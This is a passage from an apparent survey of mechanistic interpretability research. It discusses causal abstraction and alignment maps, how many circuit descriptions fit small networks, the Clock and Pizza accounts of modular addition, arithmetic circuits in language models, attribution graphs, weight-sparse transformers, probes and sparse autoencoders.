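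Whoever built the map, not the network, did the computation that the algorithm describes. They looked up p and q in the two coordinates, worked out the XOR, and chose an activation that already contained the right answer. The same trick would work for a different algorithm, which computes V = "p and q" and then answers 1 if at least one bit is 1 and V is 0. Only the choices for the twelve pairs would change.

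The full proof repeats this layer by layer. The first two assumptions let a single coordinate identify everything about the input so far. Countability ensures that an unused activation is always available, because inputs and swaps can produce only countably many combinations, while uncountably many activations lead to each output.

### Untrained networks that pass

Such a map exists in theory, but a computer might never find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this by replacing the rotation with reversible neural networks of various sizes. On the task of comparing two pairs, rotations gave much lower accuracy at the third layer of a small network than at earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. With the more flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer.

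They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the same task, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy.

The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to finish sentences such as one in which Kristi finds a mango with Juana and gives it to somebody, where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm used one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answered with the other name. The researchers tested four sizes of the Pythia language model, from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the algorithm matched every untrained model with 100% accuracy.

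The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because they can't do the task, but the experiments include them. A network that can't name Juana can't be running a procedure for naming her, so the map must have supplied the procedure.

However, a third algorithm for the comparison task, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% even with the flexible map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small for this algorithm, because the network seemed to keep the necessary information. Geiger and colleagues see the difficulty as a sign of how contrived the required maps are.

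The other result is that accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names, much as the two-bit map is a list of particular cases.

### Thousands of descriptions of one small network

The alignment maps in these experiments were very flexible, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that simple maps don't leave a single correct description either. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list nearly every candidate description, and they allowed only simple matches, in which a neuron or group of neurons stands for a variable and certain ranges of activation count as 0 or 1.

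Their first example was another network for XOR, with two hidden layers of three units. They searched it in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then looked for readings of each circuit that treated its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and fitted the activations. They found 45,543 readings, or about 536 per circuit.

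The second search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. It found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, so testing more candidates might well have produced more matches.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings of a network's circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left the network fewer spare units.

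These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two descriptions as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places, but a network can contain two working copies of a mechanism, and then both descriptions are partly right. Descriptions that give the same network different algorithms are harder to reconcile. If the network checks whether both bits are 1 in one description, and whether only the first bit is 1 in another, they can't both be the single account of how it computes XOR.

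It is also unclear how far the result extends to large networks, where nobody can list every candidate. Méloux and colleagues tested a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Whether a high-level description of a network needs to be unique depends on what the description is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and they don't have to choose between them. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept any description that works. But someone who wants to know what the network is doing can't conclude that a description is the true one just because it passed the test.

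### Simpler maps and new inputs

The most obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to forbid complicated maps. If only rotations are allowed, the two-bit trick no longer works in general. Some evidence also suggests that rotations reflect what a model has learned. For the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end, whereas an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start.

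The restriction to linear maps is hard to justify because it assumes that networks store variables as directions in their activations, which is itself a claim about how networks work. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that demonstrably store them in a non-linear way, but add that nobody had yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma because researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, while those who allow any map will find variables that it doesn't use. They find the linear results intuitively convincing but admit that they can't say formally why. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that these maps had learned some of the task too.

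Geiger and colleagues instead accept the theorem's conclusion and keep the permissive definition, under which nearly every network implements nearly every suitable algorithm. In their view, a map that meets the definition is still useful because it shows how to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, but it may not be a good explanation.

They illustrate this with a circuit that compares two pairs of objects. It checks whether the first pair matches and separately works out the final answer from all four objects in a single step, but it never checks the second pair by itself. Still, the second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer agree, so a suitable map can recover "the second pair matches" as a variable. By the permissive definition, the circuit therefore implements the ordinary method of checking each pair and comparing the results, though many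 people would say it doesn't.

Geiger and colleagues think this reluctance comes from people expecting an explanation to cover more than the few cases already tested. For example, a child who has learned to compare each pair and then compare the results should be able to do the task with arrows too, as long as the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. A good description of a network should support predictions like that. It should also be compact, and its variables should correspond to things native to how the system works, so that new inputs reach them in the normal way.

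Researchers can therefore test a map by training it on some inputs and trying it on quite different ones. The map for the third adding network would pass, because the formula S = (2h₁ + h₂)/5 works for numbers of any size. The map that matched untrained language models failed when the names changed. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study by Huang and co-authors in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on changed versions of a task. For instance, the currency in a question about whether a price falls between two numbers might change from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

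Requiring a map to generalise to new inputs doesn't solve everything. A network with two input bits has only four possible inputs, so a map that covers all four can't be tested on new ones. For an open-ended task, researchers have to decide which new inputs are a fair test. For example, if a description fails on inputs involving Turkish lira, it may have been wrong all along, or the network may use a different method for lira.

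### Counting the length of a description

Another way to rule out contrived maps is to penalize long descriptions of them. The formula for the third adding network takes one line and covers every possible swap. The two-bit map needs a separate entry for each mismatched pair of inputs, which means n(n − 1) entries for n inputs. Four inputs require 12 entries, and 1,000 inputs require 999,000.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make length part of the definition of a good explanation. They start from the minimum description length principle, which treats an explanation as a way of sending a message in as few bits as possible. The full cost of describing a network's behaviour is

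length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the behaviour.

An explanation exact enough to need no corrections may be very long, while a short, vague one needs many. Since researchers have complete access to the network, Gauderis and colleagues limit how unfaithful an explanation may be and look for the shortest one within that limit, rather than simply minimising the combined length of the explanation and its corrections. They also require the explanation to be accurate about each part of the network it explains, not only the final output.

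The length of an explanation of a neural network can be divided into the length of a description of the network's parts and their connections, and the length of an interpretation of those parts in human terms. The sum of the two is provably never less than the length of the shortest possible version of the explanation, so researchers can shorten the explanation by reducing the sum. A computer can calculate the length of the description. Breaking a network into simpler parts is an improvement only if it shortens the description by at least as much as it lengthens the interpretation.

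This makes the trade-off between accuracy and complexity explicit, and a list of 999,000 special cases would do badly. But a description's length depends on what the reader already knows, and Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of interpretation varies from person to person. They propose a framework but don't test it on real networks, so we don't yet know how often the shortest description is the right one.

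Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone could determine which description is correct. In their small networks, it never singled out one description, and they ask whether a researcher should dismiss a completely different account because it involves one more unit. Preferring simpler descriptions seems to be a good way to eliminate absurd ones but a poor way to choose between those that are sensible.

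### Comparing networks without describing them

If descriptions are hard to specify, researchers might test whether two networks work in the same way without describing how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a method for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make variants of each network by altering only parts that don't affect how it does the task, so each variant should have the same high-level description as the original. They then check whether the original's activations are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other network.

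If the two networks share a description, the variant should be closer in about half the comparisons. If they don't, it should be closer in nearly all of them. Sun and Toneva turn this into a score called congruity, which is 1 if the variant is closer in exactly half the comparisons and 0 if it is closer in all of them.

One test of the method used networks whose algorithms were already known. Their task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test used six hand-written algorithms, four that sort the list first and two that count, with 100 transformers produced for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected broader similarities of approach.

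Sun and Toneva next compared trained language models on the task of naming who receives an object. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. The result suggests that researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one many times larger.

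The method avoids choosing among thousands of descriptions, but it depends on some of the same assumptions. It measures similarity with linear maps, and someone must already know which parts of a language model are irrelevant to the task. Two networks can also be congruent without anyone understanding either of them.

### Testing the tests

Experiments can partly settle whether these scores can tell true descriptions from false ones. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) collected ten systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known. The systems include a gas of simulated particles that obeys a gas law, a population of predators and prey, several electronic circuits, and a transformer that a compiler built from a known program. For each system, the researchers also made false descriptions by altering the system,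 the description or the map between them.

They compared more than thirty measures. Some checked only whether the description gave the right outputs, and others checked whether information about its variables was present inside the system. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated the true descriptions from the false ones.

Interchange intervention accuracy did less well when the researchers planted six subtle faults in small models, detecting two of them. It measures only the final output, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables. It also never changes the parts of the network that the description leaves out. Suppose an adding network had a third unit that stayed at zero for small numbers but added to the output for large ones. A researcher who tested only small numbers and swapped only the first two units would never notice the third unit's effect.

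The researchers therefore designed a new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error. It changes several variables at once, compares the resulting values in the network and the description, and averages the differences. It also puts random values into the parts that the description ignores. If those parts don't matter, this should have no effect. The measure detected all six faults, while a version without the random values missed two. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but rare errors needed more. When a false description of a sorting program was wrong only if the first number in the list was the smallest, the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list.

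These results are encouraging for researchers who already have a sensible map. But the benchmark supplied the correct maps, and its designers point out that the new measure doesn't by itself prevent a contrived map from passing.

A score also depends on which interventions the researchers choose. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treated compressed versions of a digit classifier as descriptions of the original and swapped random selections of their units. The best compressed network agreed with the original 69% of the time when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, and 99% of the time when the chance was 10%. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reported only the second would make the description look much better.

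Asiaee's method adds a margin of error that remains valid even if researchers watch the results come in and stop testing when they like. With the more efficient of two ways of calculating this margin, 64 tests were enough to establish that the 99% network was at least 90% faithful under the milder swaps. Asiaee says this makes the estimate of the score reliable but leaves open whether the description captures the real causal structure.

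### Descriptions that pass but are too long

These conditions don't require that a person be able to understand the description. Every network is a perfect abstraction of itself, since a translation that changes nothing meets the condition for every possible intervention. The full list of a language model's weights would therefore get an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even though it is unreadable.

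Length limits make descriptions easier to understand only up to a point, because the shortest faithful description of a large model might still run to millions of lines. Gauderis and colleagues note that a concise description isn't necessarily easy to interpret, and that nobody can work out how all the parts interact if the diagram of them becomes large enough. They hope that compression will usually favour human concepts, because the regularities that help a network with a task are often the ones that people use to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture explanatory optimism. The proofs don't depend on it, but without it there is little reason to expect a short description to be easy to understand.

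One of the benchmark systems is the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Méloux and colleagues simulated its transistors and paired the simulation with two correct higher-level descriptions, one in terms of logic gates and one in terms of the instructions that programmers write. A programmer can predict what the chip will do from a short list of instructions, but could not follow a record of every gate.

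## Networks whose algorithm has been recovered

Unlike the 6502 processor, whose designers published a list of its instructions, a trained network comes with no description of its algorithm, so researchers have to work it out from the weights and activations. They have done this most thoroughly for small networks that do one kind of arithmetic, and have since tried it on parts of language models.

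### Adding by turning

In modular arithmetic, counting goes back to zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks work this way. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12. The same sum can be done with angles. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 hours.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and then studied its weights to find out how it did the sums. In their account it uses the clock method, with 113 numbers round the circle:

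1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The point for a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle that the point moves when a goes up by 1.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for their sum, using the rule cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar rule for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
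4. It does this on five circles with different values of w, and adds up the scores.

Several circles work better than one because a single circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

This scoring formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and 433 of the 512 units in its main layer each responded mostly to one circle. Tests that changed the network gave more convincing evidence. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of those 433 units with values calculated from sines and cosines, the network's error rose by only 3% and its accuracy stayed the same. Deleting everything from the outputs except the five circles' contributions reduced the error by 70%, so the explanation had left out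 little that helped. When they removed the ten directions that the output was supposed to depend on (a sine and a cosine for each circle), the network did worse than random guessing.

Anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow this algorithm, but it hardly helps them predict the network's answers, because the trained network is almost always right and knowing that it adds modulo 113 is enough. The algorithm is more useful for explaining how the network learned to add. Early in training, the network memorised its examples and did badly on all other pairs. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, it quickly became almost perfect on those too, a jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five circles and found that the clock method had grown gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the memorised answers were still there. The jump came later, as a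 training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Later work found that a network can do the same task in what looks like a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position in the text draws on the others. The other had fixed attention. This difference matters because the Clock algorithm has to multiply, and ordinary attention is a convenient way to do it.

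The network with fixed attention seemed to average the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and the point halfway between them lies at 225 degrees. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies at 45 degrees, directly across the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on the line through these two points. The network therefore only has to find which sum's line is closest to the midpoint. These lines divide the clock face into slices, like a pizza.

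This method has a weakness that the Clock doesn't share. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, which is on every line. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the right answer should get a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues observed this pattern. They rated each network from 0 to 1, with a higher rating meaning that the right answer's score depended less on the distance between the two numbers. The network with fixed attention got 0.17 and the ordinary one got 0.85. When they kept only one of the fixed-attention network's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The network then got only 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle can be closer together on another.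 Other networks used stranger procedures that didn't involve circles.

To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues listed one layer's outputs for every input and confirmed that it does this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this shows what the layer does but not how, and explains the layer's computation as a form of numerical integration.

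In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute whether there were ever two algorithms. They re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, along with hundreds of new ones, and grouped all the units that used the same frequency instead of looking at single units. In both published networks, the inputs formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, rather than the bare circle that the Clock would produce. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

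An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, identifies the shared algorithm as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the theorem, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows down the answer, though only roughly, and the network outputs the number that best fits all of them. At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, much as recursive and iterative programs are two ways of computing a factorial.

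The newest results don't settle the matter. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks for addition modulo 31 that score between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong and colleagues' measure, which is more Clock-like than the original Clock. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied networks that receive the two numbers side by side, and the outputs of these networks also hardly depend on the distance between the numbers, even though their first layer doesn't contain the Clock's circle. A high score is therefore evidence against the Pizza, but it doesn't establish that a network uses the Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also warns against relying on a good fit, since the Clock's formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial Pizza data. Nanda and colleagues' 95% is higher, but it is weaker evidence for the Clock than it first seemed.

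All of these accounts include the circles, the frequencies and the final scoring. Researchers still disagree about how the network combines two points into one before the scoring, even though it is small enough to test on every possible input.

How intelligible a network seems can also depend on the mathematics people use to analyze it. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number appeared to use every frequency at once, which suggested a more complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they looked complicated because the numbers had been put in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, repeating every six numbers. In this list 4 is fourth and 5 is fifth, and adding their places shows that their product is ninth. The ninth number is the same as the third, which is 6, and 4 × 5 = 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. When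 the numbers are arranged around a circle in this order, only a few frequencies remain, and multiplication becomes another case of addition by rotation.

### How language models add

A language model learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, so it might do sums quite differently from a network trained only on arithmetic. There are three main accounts of how language models do sums.

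Nikankin and co-authors describe a network that does arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. They found units that respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit. No single unit computes the sum, but enough of these rules together usually pick out the right answer.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes parallel paths that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers. Given 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is a little over 90. Another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results together give 95.

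In the third account, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month is six months after August. The model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February, rather than move six places round a circle, even though it represents the months in one.

Feucht and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions, which copy part of the model's activation from one prompt into another. When they copied the result of the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Interventions of this kind gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, though that figure includes cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a month question, the model answered February. The model often computed the correct sum even when it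 got the month wrong. For questions like "twenty months after October", 63% of interventions produced the correct sum (30 in this case), so the mistake must have come after the addition.

Much of the computation takes place in 28 units, about 0.2% of the units in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other units reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 responds in a repeating pattern as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

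These periods suggest that the three accounts might describe similar machinery at different levels. Suppose that the sum is 14. The units with period 2 indicate that it is even, and those with period 5 indicate that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so the last digit must be 4. The longer periods separate 14 from 4, 24 and 34. The short periods would then be Anthropic's path for the last digit, and the long ones its path for rough size. A unit that responds to odd sums would look like a rule of thumb if it were studied in isolation.

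That is a guess, because the studies used different models and Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may be specific to Llama. Researchers also disagree about how systematic the machinery is. A set of periods should produce regular errors, whereas a loose collection of rules should have gaps in unpredictable places. One experiment supports periods. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two units with period 2, the model shifted towards neighbouring answers, which were odd when the correct answer was even and vice versa.

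Flexible alignment maps can match almost any algorithm to a network, but this is less of a concern here because Feucht and colleagues used only linear maps with at most 16 dimensions. They could also use the patterns they found in ordinary addition to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, though they had to amplify the patterns tenfold. They did not work out how the model converts a sum of 14 into February.

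*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general adding circuit is a reason to trust the model on untested sums, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the output. The second condition is hard to meet. Llama answered only 82% of the questions about months correctly, even when the number of months was 12 or fewer, and most of its errors came when the answer went past December. Someone who had read only about the adding circuit would have expected Llama to do better.

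### What attribution graphs leave out

Anthropic's account of addition came from a method that works on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's ordinary layers and left its attention unchanged. The substitute imitates those layers using a dictionary of up to 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active for each word or word fragment. An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly they affected one another and the output. When a test model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for outputting D, A and G.

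"National" has little effect in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly influences attention, which the method doesn't explain. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved.

The substitute is also imperfect. For an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next word or fragment as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones where it was more than 80% confident. To make a graph, the researchers add a correction at each step so that the final output matches exactly, but these corrections are numbers with no explanation. Because a perfect match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, the researchers also altered features in the original model and found that the effects mostly agreed with the graph.

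The graphs are also hard to read because of their size. The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but the result can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People then have to group and label the features before anyone can read the graph. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which includes the Dallas question, reports that the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

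These percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single figure for how much of the model people understand. One graph might account for 80% of an answer and still be unreadable. Another might be easy to read but omit the attention step that mattered most.

### Models trained to have fewer connections

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth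 the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. In the sparse model, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the researchers could draw all of it.

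Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the model closes two if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 10 words or symbols give an average of 0.2, but in 100 they give 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The model should therefore close only one bracket when a nested list is long, and close two when it needs one if an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket. Gao and colleagues found that it made both mistakes. Long lists also caused the first mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had traced.

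This is better evidence of intelligibility than the modular addition studies. A reader who knew the algorithm could predict when the model would fail to close its brackets correctly, while a reader who knew only the task would expect it to succeed.

Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks this closely, chosen because their circuits looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. The circuit for tracking whether a variable held text or a set was only partly readable. The parts used in these circuits also have other connections. Those in the quotation circuit have 41 in total, and the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, so understanding a part's role in one task doesn't show everything it does. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models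 have an explanation of their own, which isn't true of ordinary models.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect this kind of model ever to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use a single mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

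### Tasks chosen for being tractable

These studies show that some trained networks contain algorithms that people can write down, follow and use to predict surprising behaviour. They give little idea of how common such networks are. Modular addition has a compact mathematical solution and few enough inputs to check them all. Gao and colleagues started with 20 simple tasks and picked the simplest-looking circuits. Researchers are also more likely to publish an algorithm they have found than a failed search.

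Casper's second puzzle is a useful exception, because he chose the rule before anyone knew whether the network had learned it. The network hadn't learned the rule and mostly interpolated between examples. This is only one network, but it shows that a network trained on a simple task doesn't always learn a simple algorithm.

Algorithms could be harder to recover from networks that do more complex tasks. Gao and colleagues expect that their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, and they accept that such models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and say that it may widen as models grow. Anthropic's attribution graphs succeeded on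 about a quarter of the prompts its researchers chose, which is the closest thing to an estimate of how often the search succeeds.

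## Experiments that attach human concepts to internal states

Recovering a whole algorithm takes a lot of work and often fails. Researchers can instead ask the smaller question of whether some pattern in a network's activations stands for a human concept, such as past tense or a person's name. They can choose a concept and search a trained network for it, build a network that has to use concepts chosen beforehand, or collect patterns and then name them.

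### Probes, bottlenecks and dictionaries

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activation as its input. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers, because they take a reading inside the network without changing it. To look for past tense, a researcher runs the network on thousands of labelled sentences and records the activation h at one layer for each. The probe then computes

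p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h means multiplying each number in the activation by its own weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for sentences in the past tense and close to 0 for the rest. With h = (2, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = 0, for example, w·h is 1 and p is about 0.73. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the layer contains information about tense. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers tested language networks for grammatical categories, sentence length and much else.

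Koh and co-authors proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020. These networks predict a set of named concepts from the input, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might score "black wings" and "hooked beak" before it names a species. A person can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

The advantage over a probe is that the network can't reach an answer without going through the concepts. But a concept's score can carry more information than the concept's name describes. Suppose "black wings" gets 0.91 for crows and 0.94 for ravens. Both scores mean the wings are black, yet the last step could use the difference to tell the two species apart. Someone also has to choose the concepts and label the training pictures, which is manageable for birds but hard to imagine for a general-purpose language model.

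A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, and the autoencoder gives it a strength zᵢ, which is never negative and usually zero. Adding up the directions times their strengths gives an approximation ĥ. The classic version learns the dictionary by minimising

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ.

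The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose that the activation is (2.6, 0.8) and that the dictionary contains "French text" at (1, 0), "a person's name" at (0.6, 0.8) and "a question" at (0, 1). Then

(2.6, 0.8) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8),

so the activation is two parts French and one part name. It is also exactly 2.6 parts French and 0.8 parts question. Both sums use two features and have no error, so only the penalty separates them. It favours the name, because those strengths add up to 3 and the others to 3.4. Many newer autoencoders, known as TopK, have no such penalty and simply keep the k strongest features. With k = 2, the two sums would be equally good.

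After training, a person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. The mathematics comes from decades of research on sparse coding. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to language models with billions of weights.

### Present, used and correctly labelled

A successful probe shows only that information is present. For example, a probe could perfectly read the spare copy of an input in the two-bit XOR network, even though nothing in that network uses that copy.

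Trained networks also contain information they don't need. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Ravichander and co-authors found that models encoded linguistic properties irrelevant to their training task. In the same year, Elazar and co-authors found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour depends on the property the probe detects. Similarly, scientists can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object.

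A probe may also compute part of the answer itself, as flexible alignment maps do. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang suggested checking for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns these almost as well as the real labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change that information and watch the output. Distributed alignment search does this from the start. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The task was to name who receives an object. For example, the right name to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one on every prompt, by an average of 3.73 points.

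Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2's activation at the end of the prompt and found features that were strongly active when one particular name was the answer. Removing such a feature reduced the right name's lead by 0.7 points, so the network does use it. But when Munigety removed fifteen of these features at once, GPT-2 still got 98% of the prompts right. Features that responded more exclusively to one name also tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56).

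One likely reason is that the names were also represented elsewhere. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole dictionary. Later parts of the network may also have compensated for the missing features. Munigety thinks such partial influence is typical of real language models. This may be right, but the evidence comes from one small model and one task.

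Researchers often test a feature's label by giving it to a language model and asking the model to pick out the texts on which the feature is active. A good detection score means that the label accurately describes when the feature is active, but not necessarily what the feature does. When Munigety reworded the prompts or used unfamiliar names and objects, the features' effects on the answer weakened considerably, even where the features were active at the same times as before. The label "Mary is the answer" would still have accurately described when such a feature was active, but it would have been misleading about the feature's role in choosing the name.

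A more serious problem is that features can get high detection scores even when the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using autoencoders trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Heap and co-authors had reported much the same in 2025. Even a random network's activations depend on the words it receives, so a feature may respond to one word or word fragment, and a label can accurately describe that. A dictionary full of accurate labels therefore isn't evidence that the network has learned any concepts.

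### Training the autoencoder again

If a feature belongs to the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations ought to find it too. Researchers test this by changing only the random numbers from which training starts, known as the seed. They usually count two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Two random directions rarely meet this threshold, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are nearly always close to perpendicular. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one autoencoder's dictionary of features and found that none of them matched any in the other's.

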